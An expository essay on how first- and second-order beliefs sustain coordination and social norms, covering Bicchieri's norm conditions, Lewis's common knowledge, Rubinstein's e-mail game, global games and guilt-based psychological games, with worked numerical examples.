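# First-order and second-order beliefs in strategic interaction and how they sustain norms

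## What first-order and second-order beliefs are, and what makes a rule a norm

In game theory and the study of social norms, a first-order belief is a belief about what other people do or will do. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, including what they expect of you and what they think is right. A "higher-order belief" is any belief of the second order or above. People need such beliefs whenever their best choice depends on what others choose, as when they decide which side of the road to drive on, whether to sell a share that others may be about to sell, or whether to pay into a common fund.

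David Hume argued in 1740 that people can act together only if each knows what to expect of the others. Thomas Schelling in 1960 and David Lewis in 1969 made beliefs about other people's beliefs central to the theory of coordination. Later writers used the same ideas to define a social norm as, roughly, a rule that people prefer to follow provided that others follow it and think people ought to.

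### The joint project game

Ana and Ben each decide whether to join a shared project. They choose simultaneously, without talking first. If both join, each gets 10. Anyone who joins alone gets 0, and anyone who stays out gets 6 whatever the other does.

Suppose Ana thinks that Ben will join with probability p. This probability is her first-order belief. Joining gives her 10 if Ben joins and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 10p on average. Staying out gives her 6 for certain, so joining is at least as good as staying out when p is at least 0.6.

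The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which each person's choice is the best reply to the other's. Either both people join or both stay out. They both prefer the equilibrium in which they join, but they can end up in the other without either making a mistake. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives a version in which two hunters get 2 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who settles for a hare gets 1 for certain, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The threshold there is one half. In general, it is the safe payoff divided by the joint one, so a higher safe payoff makes people harder to recruit.

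Ben faces the same payoffs as Ana, so he joins only if he thinks there is at least a 0.6 chance that she will join. Ana's p, her estimate of the chance that Ben joins, therefore depends on how likely she thinks it is that he has that much confidence in her. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes. If she puts the chance at 0.7, joining is worth 7 and she joins; if she puts it at 0.4, joining is worth 4 and she stays out.

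Ana stays out, however much they both want the project. She knows that Ben would rather have 10 than 6, but she doubts that he expects her to join. If he is in fact 90 per cent sure that she will, he joins alone and gets 0.

The reasoning continues past the second order, because Ben's confidence in Ana depends on his view of her confidence in him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this regress with Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Robert should look for Liz on the second floor only if he expects her to go there. She will go there only if she expects him to, so he has to consider what she expects, which depends on what she thinks he expects.

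People often avoid the regress by looking at past behavior. If Ana has watched Ben join twenty projects, she can estimate p by counting, without considering what he believes. *The Rules We Live By* likewise says that first-order expectations are enough for established conventions. Second-order beliefs matter most when people have little past behavior to go on or suspect that it will soon stop being a reliable guide.

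### Common knowledge

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Each student arrives knowing about the delay, but each may think that she is the only one who knows. Then one of them says aloud that the instructor told him so. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows.

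This difference can affect what people do. Before the remark, a student who would go for coffee only if the others came too had no good reason to get up, but afterwards the student may have one. Common knowledge that both players will join would likewise settle the joint project game. How far people can coordinate without common knowledge is a harder question for the theory of coordination.

### What people do and what people think right

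In the joint project game, Ana wonders what Ben will do and what he predicts she will do. No belief in the game is about whether either of them ought to join. But people also hold beliefs about what others think is right, and Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes these from beliefs about what people do and from a person's own opinion of what is right.

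| Belief | Example | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Personal normative belief | "One ought not to drop litter." | The person's own view; some surveys call it first-order |
| Empirical expectation | "Most people here do not drop litter." | First-order |
| Normative expectation | "Most people here think one ought not to drop litter." | Second-order |

A person's first-order and second-order beliefs can differ. *The Rules We Live By* cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

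Bicchieri predicts that when a person's own view conflicts with what she believes the group's view to be, the perceived group view will guide her actions. The older evidence for this is suggestive at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur in which the main influence on discriminatory behaviour was what people believed society told them to do, rather than what they personally thought. But the entry describes the evidence linking attitudes to behaviour as mixed, and notes that the studies did not carefully distinguish between types of normative belief.

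Authors also count orders differently, which causes much confusion. Bicchieri starts counting at beliefs about other people. An empirical expectation is first-order because it concerns what others do, and a normative expectation is second-order because it concerns what others believe. Survey researchers often start one step earlier, calling the respondent's own opinion the first-order belief and her guess at other people's opinions the second-order belief. The normative expectation is still second-order under that scheme, but the empirical expectation has no obvious place in it.

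Models of guilt use a third scheme. They are psychological games, in which a player's payoff depends on beliefs as well as actions. In these games, a first-order belief is about the other players' strategies, and a second-order belief is about the other players' first-order beliefs (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020, *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*). Ana's second-order belief is then about what Ben expects her to do, not what he thinks she ought to do.

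"Ben is counting on me to join" and "Ben thinks I have a duty to join" are both second-order beliefs, and either can hold without the other. A lender, for example, may think that her brother ought to repay her without expecting him to. Bicchieri's wording has changed on this point. Her 2006 condition was that others expect one to conform, and she allowed that this might be only a prediction from past behaviour. By 2014 the condition was that others believe one *ought* to conform. It is therefore worth checking whether researchers who report a finding about "second-order beliefs" asked people about predictions or about approval.

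### Coordination games and dilemmas

Cooperation is easier in the joint project game because Ana wants to join once she is confident that Ben will. Many useful rules apply to situations where someone who is confident that others will cooperate still does not want to.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in *The Rules We Live By*, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose Ana believes that Ben will cooperate with probability p. Her expected payoff is 3p if she cooperates and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 if she defects, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is.

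So no first-order belief, however optimistic, gives Ana a material reason to cooperate. Her beliefs about Ben's confidence in her don't give her one either, since in the joint project game they mattered only by changing p. Dodging a fare and skipping one's turn at a shared chore are roughly similar to this game, because each person gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Bicchieri calls such games mixed-motive because the players' interests conflict even though they could gain jointly.

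A rule that solves a coordination problem largely sustains itself, but a rule that tells people to cooperate in a dilemma needs further support. In Bicchieri's theory, much of that support comes from beliefs about what others think one ought to do.

### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

Her definition starts from a rule, a population and a type of situation in which interests conflict in this way. The rule is a social norm in that population if enough people meet two conditions. They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type, and they prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it. The second belief may include the belief that those others will sanction rule-breakers, with anything from gossip to a fine. Some people comply only because of that prospect, while others comply without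 it because they consider it legitimate for others to expect them to follow the rule.

The words "provided that" matter most because they make the preference conditional. If either expectation goes, the wish to comply should go too. "Enough" is a threshold, similar to the 0.6 in the joint project game, and it can differ from one person to the next. Behaviour depends on whether someone *believes* that her threshold has been reached, and that belief may be wrong.

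For people who meet these conditions and hold both expectations, the dilemma changes shape. They now rank joint cooperation first and joint defection second, with defecting on a cooperator third and cooperating alone last. That is a coordination game with two equilibria, and p matters again. (Bicchieri also writes this down as a utility function, in which breaking the norm carries a cost.)

A fair objection to Bicchieri's account is that it assumes what it should explain, because people who are given a preference for conforming will of course conform. She presents the account as a rational reconstruction, not a description of how people deliberate, and accepts that it must be judged by its predictions. The most important prediction is that behaviour will change when expectations change and everything else stays the same.

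Under this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody is seen following it, because the conditions concern what people would do if they held the right expectations. *The Rules We Live By* illustrates this with Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Their efforts to avoid owing favours make little sense unless a norm of returning favours existed.

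A norm can also survive even though most people privately dislike it. In Bicchieri's example, many women in a community would rather not wear a veil, but each takes the others' veils as a sign of conviction and concludes that they expect her to wear one too. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold one view and wrongly think that most others hold another.

Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors proposed a rival to Bicchieri's definition in 2013, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the two together. They count a principle as a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members hold the matching normative attitude themselves, and a significant proportion know that this is so. A veil that almost nobody believes in would seem to fail both conditions. The definitions differ on whether a norm needs real support or only apparent support. For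 explaining what people do, Bicchieri's has the advantage of covering unpopular rules, which are often the ones people want to change.

### Habits, conventions and moral rules

People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to. This is a shared habit rather than a norm, because nobody wears a coat on account of that expectation. Each person would still wear one if everyone else stopped.

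A convention depends only on expectations about behaviour. A trader on an exchange floor uses the standard hand signals because the other traders use them. If she invents her own, she loses the sale, even if nobody blames her for it. In Bicchieri's terms, a convention requires an empirical expectation and a conditional preference, and a social norm also requires a normative expectation. This difference follows from the arithmetic above. Expecting others to comply is reason enough to comply in a coordination game, but it does not reduce the temptation to defect in a dilemma.

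A moral rule, in this scheme, is one that a person holds to regardless of what others do. Bicchieri's test is to look at the excuses people give for breaking a rule. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but few people would accept a soldier's plea that he murdered prisoners because his comrades did. The distinction is not sharp, and she concedes in the 2006 chapter that even a commitment against killing can give way in a community where violence is routine. The content of a rule does not determine its type either. One woman may wear the veil out of religious conviction, while her neighbour may wear it because of what people would say if she did not.

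Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, use child marriage to illustrate why the classification matters in practice. If parents marry off their daughters early because of a social norm, a campaign has to change both what they think others do and what they think others approve of. If only what others do matters to them, changing that belief is enough. If they regard early marriage as a moral duty, or believe that an unmarried girl is in danger of rape, information about other families will not change their behavior. An observer cannot tell from the number of marriages alone which of these reasons parents have.

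Rules also change type over time, and the joint project game illustrates one reason. If Ben joins and Ana does not, she gets 4 less than she could have, but he gets 10 less, so he has grounds for complaint. Bicchieri suggests that stag hunters in this position might begin to punish anyone who leaves to chase a hare, which could turn the convention into a full social norm.

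## Theory of coordination: how deep beliefs about beliefs must go

David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that a regularity such as driving on the right persists because each driver keeps right if she expects the others to. She expects them to because she thinks they expect the same of her. Lewis also required these expectations to be common knowledge. Taken literally, that means infinitely many layers of belief about belief, which nobody has. Much of the theory of coordination since then has been about how many of these layers people need and how sure they must be at each one.

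### Lewis on reasons to believe

Lewis avoided the infinity by defining common knowledge in terms of what people have *reason* to believe, which can be far more than they do believe. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets out his definition. A fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds and meets these conditions:

- Everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds.
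- A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
- A indicates the fact to everyone.

"Indicates" is a technical term here. A indicates something to Ana if having reason to believe that A holds would give her reason to believe that thing too.

Suppose an organiser tells Ana and Ben, while they sit at the same table, that a project is a good one. Ana then has reason to believe that the project is good and that Ben heard the announcement too. If she also has reason to think that he draws the same conclusions from it as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that the project is good. Ben can draw the matching conclusion about Ana. Since she has reason to think that he reasons as she does, she has reason to believe that he draws this conclusion about her, which adds another layer. The same step can be repeated for every further layer.

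Lewis described this as a chain of implications, not steps in anyone's actual reasoning. Ana has these reasons in roughly the way that someone who accepts the rules of arithmetic has reason to believe the answers to sums she will never do.

Lewis's argument has a gap, however. It relies on the principle that if A indicates to Ana both that the project is good and that Ben has reason to believe A, then A also indicates to her that Ben has reason to believe the project is good. Lewis supported this principle by supposing that people share background information and standards of inference, but he did not derive it. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, replaced it with two assumptions that together imply it. For them, "Ana has reason to believe x" means that x follows within a logic of reasoning she accepts. First, they assume that whatever A indicates to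 Ana, she has reason to believe it also indicates to Ben. Second, they assume that she can combine this with her reason to think Ben has noticed A, and so infer from A what he has reason to believe.

Vromen objects that people often have conflicting reasons, which a consistent logic does not allow. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which was a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which was a reason to think he was not. Vromen treats a reason as something like a piece of evidence, so "A indicates x to Ana" becomes "Ana has a reason to believe that A implies x". The proof then works with weaker assumptions about logic.

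These repairs are useful because they show where common knowledge comes from. The standard model, developed by the game theorist Robert Aumann, specifies what each player knows in each possible state of the world. Cubitt and Sugden (2014) point out in *Common reasoning in games* that this model leaves out the reasoning by which players come to know these things. Lewis's conditions also show how common knowledge fails. If Ana suspects that Ben was looking at his phone, the announcement no longer indicates to her that he has reason to believe it took place. If she thinks that he distrusts the organiser, she can no longer assume that he draws the same conclusions as she does.

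Conventions usually have no organiser to announce them, so past behaviour has to take the place of an announcement. If drivers have kept right for years, that indicates they will keep right tomorrow, provided that everyone projects the same pattern into the future. Many patterns fit any history, and people have to pick out the same one, which is why Cubitt and Sugden stress the role of induction and salience in Lewis's theory.

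Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge", because people can have common reason to believe something false, as they would if the organiser were wrong about the project. A more serious difficulty is that people act on what they believe, not on what they have reason to believe. Lewis thought that people form actual beliefs only for the first few layers, since each further layer takes more rationality and more confidence in the rationality of others. His theory therefore works only if a few layers are enough for coordination. In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein published an example in which no finite number of layers is enough.

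### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's electronic mail game fits the joint project game if the project is now good or bad with equal chance. A good project pays as before: 10 each if both join, 0 for joining alone, 6 for staying out. Joining a bad one always pays 0. Only Ana can see which kind it is. If it is good, her computer automatically sends Ben a message. His computer automatically replies, hers replies to the reply, and so on until the network loses a message, which happens with probability 0.1 each time. Each of them can see how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

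If the project is bad, Ana stays out. If Ben has received nothing, either the project is bad (prior probability 0.5) or it is good and the message got lost (prior probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). He therefore believes the project is bad with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Joining is worth at most 0.9 to him, so he stays out.

If Ana knows that the project is good but has had no reply, either her message was lost (probability 0.1) or it arrived and Ben's reply was lost (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). She therefore assigns a probability of 0.1/0.19, about 0.53, to her message having been lost. Ben stays out if he has received nothing, so from Ana's point of view he joins with probability at most 0.47. That is below her threshold of 0.6, so she stays out too.

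Ben's position after one message is just like hers. He knows that the project is good, but his reply has gone unanswered, so he thinks there is a 0.53 probability that it was lost. If it was, Ana has no reply and stays out, so Ben stays out too. The same argument then applies to Ana after one reply, to Ben after two messages, and so on. However many messages get through, neither joins.

After seventeen messages, Ana and Ben both know that the project is good, know that they both know, and so on for many layers, yet they act as if they had never communicated. This seems absurd, and Rubinstein himself thought that it clashed with intuition. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when larger groups meet publicly with some members absent.

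The result depends on the payoffs. If the network loses each message with probability ε, someone still waiting for an answer assigns probability ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε) to her own last message having been lost. This is above one half because an answer can only be lost if the message arrived first. So the other person joins with probability at most (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is below one half but approaches it as losses become rare. The induction therefore continues at any loss rate if the threshold is above one half, but stops once losses are rare enough if the threshold is below one half.

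Suppose staying out paid 4, making the threshold 0.4. With the same loss rate of 0.1, Ana would join a good project even before hearing back, since a 0.47 chance that Ben joins too is worth 4.7. Ben would join as soon as he had received one message. The same doubts would remain at every level of belief, but they would no longer be strong enough to change what anyone does.

### Common p-belief

In the e-mail game, Ana and Ben can come close to common knowledge in the sense that they can have many levels of knowledge about what the other knows. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different way of being close in 1989. An event is common p-belief when each person believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone else does too, and so on without end. The chain is still infinite, but each level requires something weaker than knowledge.

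They also gave a way to check for common p-belief without going through the whole chain of beliefs about beliefs. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. If such an event has happened, and whenever it happens everyone also believes with probability at least p that the project is good, then it is common p-belief that the project is good.

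If the automatic replies are switched off, Ana's computer sends a single message when the project is good, and it arrives with probability 0.9. When the project is good and the message has arrived, Ben is certain of both facts, and Ana believes with probability 0.9 that both are true. This event is therefore 0.9-evident, and it is common 0.9-belief that the project is good. That is enough to make joining an equilibrium. If Ben joins whenever he gets the message, joining a good project is worth 9 to Ana. If Ana joins every good project, joining is worth 10 to Ben once he has the message. Joint action is possible again, although both staying out is still an equilibrium too.

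Ana and Ben can therefore coordinate with one unreliable message and no reply, but not with a long exchange of confirmations. With replies, once the first message has arrived, both believe with probability at least 0.6 that the project is good. Both believe with that probability that they both believe it only if his reply has arrived as well. Each further layer requires one more message. Every exchange ends at some point, so some layer always fails, and it never becomes common 0.6-belief that the project is good. (It does become common 0.47-belief, which is why a threshold of 0.4 would be low enough.) The confirmations add certainty at the lower layers, but each one also leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

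Monderer and Samet also considered a looser standard of equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose the replies are on, and Ana and Ben agree beforehand that she will join every good project and he will join if he receives at least one message. On average the plan gives her 7.5 and him 7.8, against 6 each if nobody ever joins. Ana could do better only by staying out when no reply comes, which adds just 0.12 to her average before the project is known. Someone who ignores small gains would keep to the plan. But once Ana finds that no reply has come, joining is worth 4.7 to her and staying out is worth 6. The plan works for people who can commit in advance, or who do not reconsider at each step.

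### Global games

Small errors in people's private estimates of how good a project is can produce the same kind of doubt as the e-mail game. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with what they called global games, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied the idea to currency crises and bank runs.

Let the return from joining together be R, which could lie anywhere in a wide range. Staying out still pays 6 and joining alone still pays 0. If everyone can see R, nobody joins when it is below 6. Above 6 there are two equilibria, one in which both join and one in which both stay out, so the theory makes no prediction over much of the range. The exception is at very high values of R, where the model assumes that joining pays even for someone who joins alone.

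Now suppose that Ana and Ben each get a private estimate of R with a small error that is as likely to be high as low. Ana stays out if her estimate is below 6. If it is exactly 6, she sees an even chance that Ben's is lower and that he stays out. Joining is then worth at most 3 to her, so she also stays out at 6 and slightly above it. Ben can work this out, so he joins only if his estimate is higher still. The cutoff below which each stays out keeps rising as long as a person at the cutoff, who sees an even chance of being alone, expects less than 6 from joining.

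Similar reasoning works downward from high values of R. Ana joins if her estimate is in the safe range. If her estimate is just below that range, she thinks there is a nearly even chance that Ben's is in it. Nearly half of a very large R is still well above 6, so she joins there too, and the region in which people join spreads downward. The two processes meet where R/2 = 6, which puts the cutoff at R = 12. People join above 12 and stay out below it, even though both would be better off if they both joined whenever R is above 6.

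The size of the errors does not affect the cutoff, as long as they are small. Suppose they never exceed 0.1 and Ana's estimate is 11. She knows that R is at least 10.9, so joining together is clearly better than staying out. But Ben's estimate could be as low as 10.8, in which case he must consider that hers might be 10.6. Each layer subtracts another 0.2, so after about 25 layers the chain reaches an estimate of 6, where joining is hopeless. Halving the errors only doubles the number of layers.

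At a return of 12 the threshold is 6/12, or one half. One half matters because in both games someone at the margin thinks the other person is about as likely as not to be on the wrong side of it, so people join only if even odds are good enough. In the original joint project game, the return is 10 and the threshold is 0.6, so even odds are not good enough. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if its action is the best response to even odds on what the other person will do. In the joint project game, staying out is risk-dominant, even though both people earn more if both join.

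The sharp cutoff depends on the information being private. If an organiser also publishes a sufficiently precise estimate of R, someone whose own estimate is a little low no longer thinks the other person is equally likely to act or hold back. They both rely mainly on the published figure, so the two equilibria can return. A public announcement can therefore make joint action possible at a return of 10 but can't guarantee it.

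### When people mainly want to match one another

Many coordination problems involve more than a yes-or-no choice. A firm has to set a price, and a trader has to value an asset partly by what others will pay for it. Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, study such cases with a model in which each person picks a number. She wants it to be close both to an unknown quantity y and to the numbers that certain other people pick. A network of weights represents whose choices matter to whom.

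If β is the weight that she puts on matching others, her best choice is

(1 − β) × (her expectation of y) + β × (her expectation of the others' average choice).

The others choose by the same rule, so we can substitute their choices into hers repeatedly. Her own expectation of y then gets weight 1 − β, her expectation of the others' expectations gets (1 − β)β, the next layer gets (1 − β)β², and so on. When β is 0.9, layers beyond the tenth get about 35 per cent of the weight. As β approaches 1, all the weight moves to ever higher layers, and everyone chooses nearly the same number. Golub and Morris call the limit of these layered averages the consensus expectation.

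Suppose Ana and Ben are each preparing for a festival and mostly want to prepare for the same number of visitors. Both start from an estimate of 50. Each then gets a noisy private tip about the true number and gives it a weight of 0.8, leaving 0.2 for the starting estimate. Ana's tip is 80, so she expects 74 visitors. Her best guess at Ben's tip is also 74, since his tip is a noisy reading of the same true number. She therefore expects his estimate to be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 74, or 69.2. Her guess at his guess about her estimate is 65.4, and by the tenth layer the guess is about 53. If they care almost only about matching each other, she prepares for about 50, and so does Ben, even if his tip was also 80. If they had heard that tip together, every layer would be 74 and both could prepare for 74.

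Golub and Morris show that when people start from the same prior beliefs, the consensus expectation is what everyone expected before any private information arrived, whatever the network looks like. If people have the same information but different priors, the consensus expectation is a weighted average of their prior expectations, with more weight on those whom others want to match, directly or indirectly.

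Their other results are less intuitive. Suppose everyone who is not already very optimistic thinks that the people she deals with are, on average, slightly more optimistic than she is. Under certain conditions, the consensus then rises close to the highest expectation anyone could hold, and in a market the price rises with it. Another result applies when people have different priors but agree on how to interpret the evidence. If one person's information is sufficiently less precise than everyone else's, the group coordinates on roughly what she expected before seeing any evidence. This can happen even when her information is also very precise.

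Golub and Morris treat beliefs and the network in the same way mathematically. They imagine a chain that steps from one person's private signal to another's. The probability of each step is the weight the first person puts on matching the second, multiplied by the probability she assigns to the second having that signal. Over many steps, the share of steps the chain spends at each signal stabilizes, and these shares are the weights in the consensus expectation.

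### Why people coordinate anyway

One objection is that real people do not reason through 25 layers, or even five, so the e-mail game describes nobody. Shallow reasoning would help coordination, since Ana and Ben fail only because they follow the induction all the way. Someone who thinks two or three layers ahead would see no problem after a dozen messages. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) found that people try to coordinate with only shallow shared knowledge, even when failure carries a large penalty.

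The philosopher Harvey Lederman attributed the problem to the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. His 2018 solution works in the joint project game with the replies on. Suppose Ben thinks there is a probability q that Ana joins every good project whether or not she gets a reply, and that otherwise she joins only if she gets one. After one message, Ben thinks there is a 0.47 probability that his reply arrived, in which case she certainly joins, and a 0.53 probability that it was lost, in which case she joins with probability q. He joins if 0.47 + 0.53q is at least 0.6, so q must be at least about 0.24. With that much doubt about her strict rationality, one message and one reply are enough for both of them to join.

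Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson suggested a different solution in 2001. If sending or reading messages takes time or effort, long exchanges do not happen or go unread. Ana and Ben are then closer to the case of a single message, where they can coordinate.

Neither proposal explains how people manage when they have no time to exchange messages. Lewis's theory does, because a public event gives them the whole chain of beliefs at once. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) argue that people store common knowledge as a single thought that refers to itself, roughly "we both saw it, and we both know all of this", and can work out any particular layer as needed. Participants in the two studies mostly judged public events this way. An event that everyone notices only in private does not create common knowledge.

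Coordination by public signal may not require beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas and colleagues note that corals synchronize the release of their eggs and sperm by the full moon. But humans can coordinate on things that neither evolution nor habit has prepared them for, which probably does require inferring what others know.

Lederman has also questioned whether public events produce common knowledge. In his example, the hosts of a game show let two contestants see a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another sailboat picked at random. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both contestants press a button, they win $1,000 each. Anyone who presses alone, or when the new mast is too short, pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, so the fact that it is taller than 100 cm seems entirely public. But if the mast looks 300 cm tall to one contestant, it might look 299 cm tall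 to the other, who must then allow that it might look 298 cm tall to the first. After 200 steps, this chain of possibilities reaches 100 cm. So even perfect reasoners do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and Lederman concludes that nobody ever has common knowledge of anything.

Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that people can often rule out some of the steps. If both contestants knew that someone had stolen all the masts between 100 and 300 cm, the chain would stop at the first step. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept Lederman's argument about knowledge but defend Lewis, because having reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall is compatible with not ruling out 299. The chain of "she may think that he may think" can therefore continue down to a mast that is too short, even though neither contestant has reason to believe,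 at any layer, that the mast is too short.

This seems right as an account of what "public" means, but the contestants still have to decide whether to press. Pressing is worthwhile if the other contestant is at least one-in-eleven likely to press. The doubts in Lederman's chain are like those in a global game, where even someone at the margin thinks the other person is about as likely to act as not. Doubts of that size don't stop anybody when the threshold is so low. Lederman likewise thinks that people can coordinate well without common knowledge. If pressing alone cost $10,000, the threshold would be about 0.91, and small doubts about what the other contestant saw could matter a great deal.

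Binmore (2008) argues in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* that almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society under Aumann's framework, which counts against making common knowledge part of the definition of a convention. Some people will miss any given announcement, and others will suspect that somebody missed it. But common knowledge may not need to extend across a whole society. Michael Chwe showed this around 2000 with a model of revolts in social networks, worked through in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

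In a simple example, four people are each willing to revolt only if at least three of the four do. Each knows how willing her friends are, and which of her friends are friends with one another. In the first case, the friendships form a square: Ana and Carl are both friends with Ben and Dina, but Ana and Carl are strangers, and so are Ben and Dina. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dina are all willing, which makes three. But Ben doesn't know whether Dina is willing, and for all Ana knows, Carl would never revolt. If so, Ben could not count on three people and would stay at home. Ana therefore stays at home, and by the same reasoning so does everyone else.

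The same number of friendships could be arranged so that Ana, Ben and Carl all know one another and Dina knows only Carl. The three mutual friends then have common knowledge, without any announcement, that they are all willing, and they can revolt. If two more people, who are friends with each other, would each join a revolt of five and know all three of the original friends, they can count on them and join as well. Others can then follow these two in the same way. Each new group has to know about the group it follows, but the whole population doesn't need common knowledge.

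## Theory of norms: how expectations enter the decision to comply

Expectations can make Ana cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if they change how much she values the outcomes. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this change, and they differ mainly in which of Ben's beliefs Ana cares about.

### Bicchieri's utility function

Bicchieri's 2006 book includes a utility function for people who meet her conditions for a social norm and hold the expectations that go with it. In the notation of Bicchieri and Sontuoso, if everyone's choices together are s, player i's utility is

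Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ × max max {πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0}

- πᵢ(s) is her material payoff, such as money.
- kᵢ is her sensitivity to the norm, which is zero or more.
- j is whoever breaks the norm, either i herself or someone else.
- Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm tells j to do, given the choices of everyone else, s₋ⱼ.
- The difference inside the braces is what another player, m, loses because j did something else.
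- The first maximum covers all the situations in which the norm tells j what to do, and the second covers all the players other than j. Together they pick out the largest loss.

So her utility is her material payoff minus k times the largest loss that a violation causes to someone who followed the norm.

Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma the norm is to cooperate with anyone who cooperates. If Ana defects on Ben, she gets 4 and he gets 0 instead of 3, so her utility is 4 − 3k. Cooperating with him gives her 3, which is better if k is above 1/3. If both defect, nobody has broken the norm and each still gets 1. (For Ana to prefer even joint defection to defecting on a cooperator, k has to be above 1.)

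The function also counts violations by other people. If Ben defects when Ana cooperates, she gets nothing and loses a further 3k from a sort of resentment. Cooperating is therefore risky, and if she thinks he will cooperate with probability p, she does so only if p is at least (1 + 3k)/6k. This threshold is 2/3 when k is 1 and falls towards 1/2 as k grows, so however much she cares about the norm, she never cooperates with someone she thinks will probably defect.

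This works well for rules about fairness and cooperation, but less well for others. Because only the largest loss counts, taking 1 from each of a hundred neighbours carries the same penalty as taking 1 from a single neighbour. And if breaking a rule causes nobody a loss, as with many rules about dress, the penalty is zero.

A bigger limitation is that normative expectations do not appear in the function. Bicchieri treats them as conditions for applying it, so the penalty applies in full if Ana thinks that enough people believe she ought to cooperate, and not at all otherwise. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's 2015 version includes beliefs in the function itself. Ana considers the rules that might apply, such as equal shares or the largest total, and guesses which actions people would find appropriate. From this she estimates what the others expect to receive. Her utility falls if they get less, but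 only if she believes that they will follow some rule too. This utility function falls outside ordinary game theory because it depends on what people believe as well as on what they do.

### Beliefs as part of the payoff

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989 to deal with such cases. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, quote their opening example, in which only one person makes a choice. She can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, but she enjoys surprising him, so she sends whichever gift she thinks he does not expect. If he could predict her gift, she would want to switch, so there is no equilibrium in which she is certain to send one or the other. In the only equilibrium, she is equally likely to send either.

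An ordinary game with finitely many options and a single active player always has at least one best option, so changing the values of the two gifts could not reproduce this example. Her utility has to depend on his expectation.

In an ordinary game, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends. In the psychological games of Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, it also depends on what she believed beforehand about others' strategies, about their beliefs, and so on. Games with private information also involve beliefs about beliefs, but those concern fixed facts, such as how skilled an opponent is. In a psychological game they concern people's choices, so a theory has to explain the beliefs and the choices together.

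Guilt is the simplest application to norms. Suppose Ana has 10 and can give any amount x to Ben, who she thinks expects 5. Her utility is

10 − x − g × max(0, 5 − x)

where g is her sensitivity to guilt. Up to 5, each unit she gives costs her 1 and saves her g in guilt. If g is above 1, she gives 5. If it is below 1, she gives nothing and puts up with the guilt. (At exactly 1, she is indifferent between all amounts from 0 to 5.) She never gives more than 5, since no guilt is left to avoid.

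If g is above 1, Ana gives whatever she thinks Ben expects, so many different amounts can be equilibria. If he expects 3 and she knows it, she gives 3, and his expectation is correct. The same holds if he expects 1 or 8. Two groups with the same money and the same feelings could therefore settle on quite different levels of generosity.

Ana usually has to guess what Ben expects. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to expect 2 or 8. Each unit she gives beyond the second, up to the eighth, has only an even chance of reducing her guilt, so it is worth giving only if g is above 2. She gives 2 if g is 1.5 and 8 if g is 3.

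Expectations can also change during a game. The 1989 version of the theory allowed only beliefs held before play began, and *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended it to beliefs that change during play. In one of the paper's examples, Ana can end the game with 1 for each player or trust Ben to decide. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them 2 each, or grab 4 and leave her with nothing. Guilt reduces the value of grabbing to 4 − 5b for him, where b is his estimate of how likely she thought he was to share. He therefore shares if b is above 0.4.

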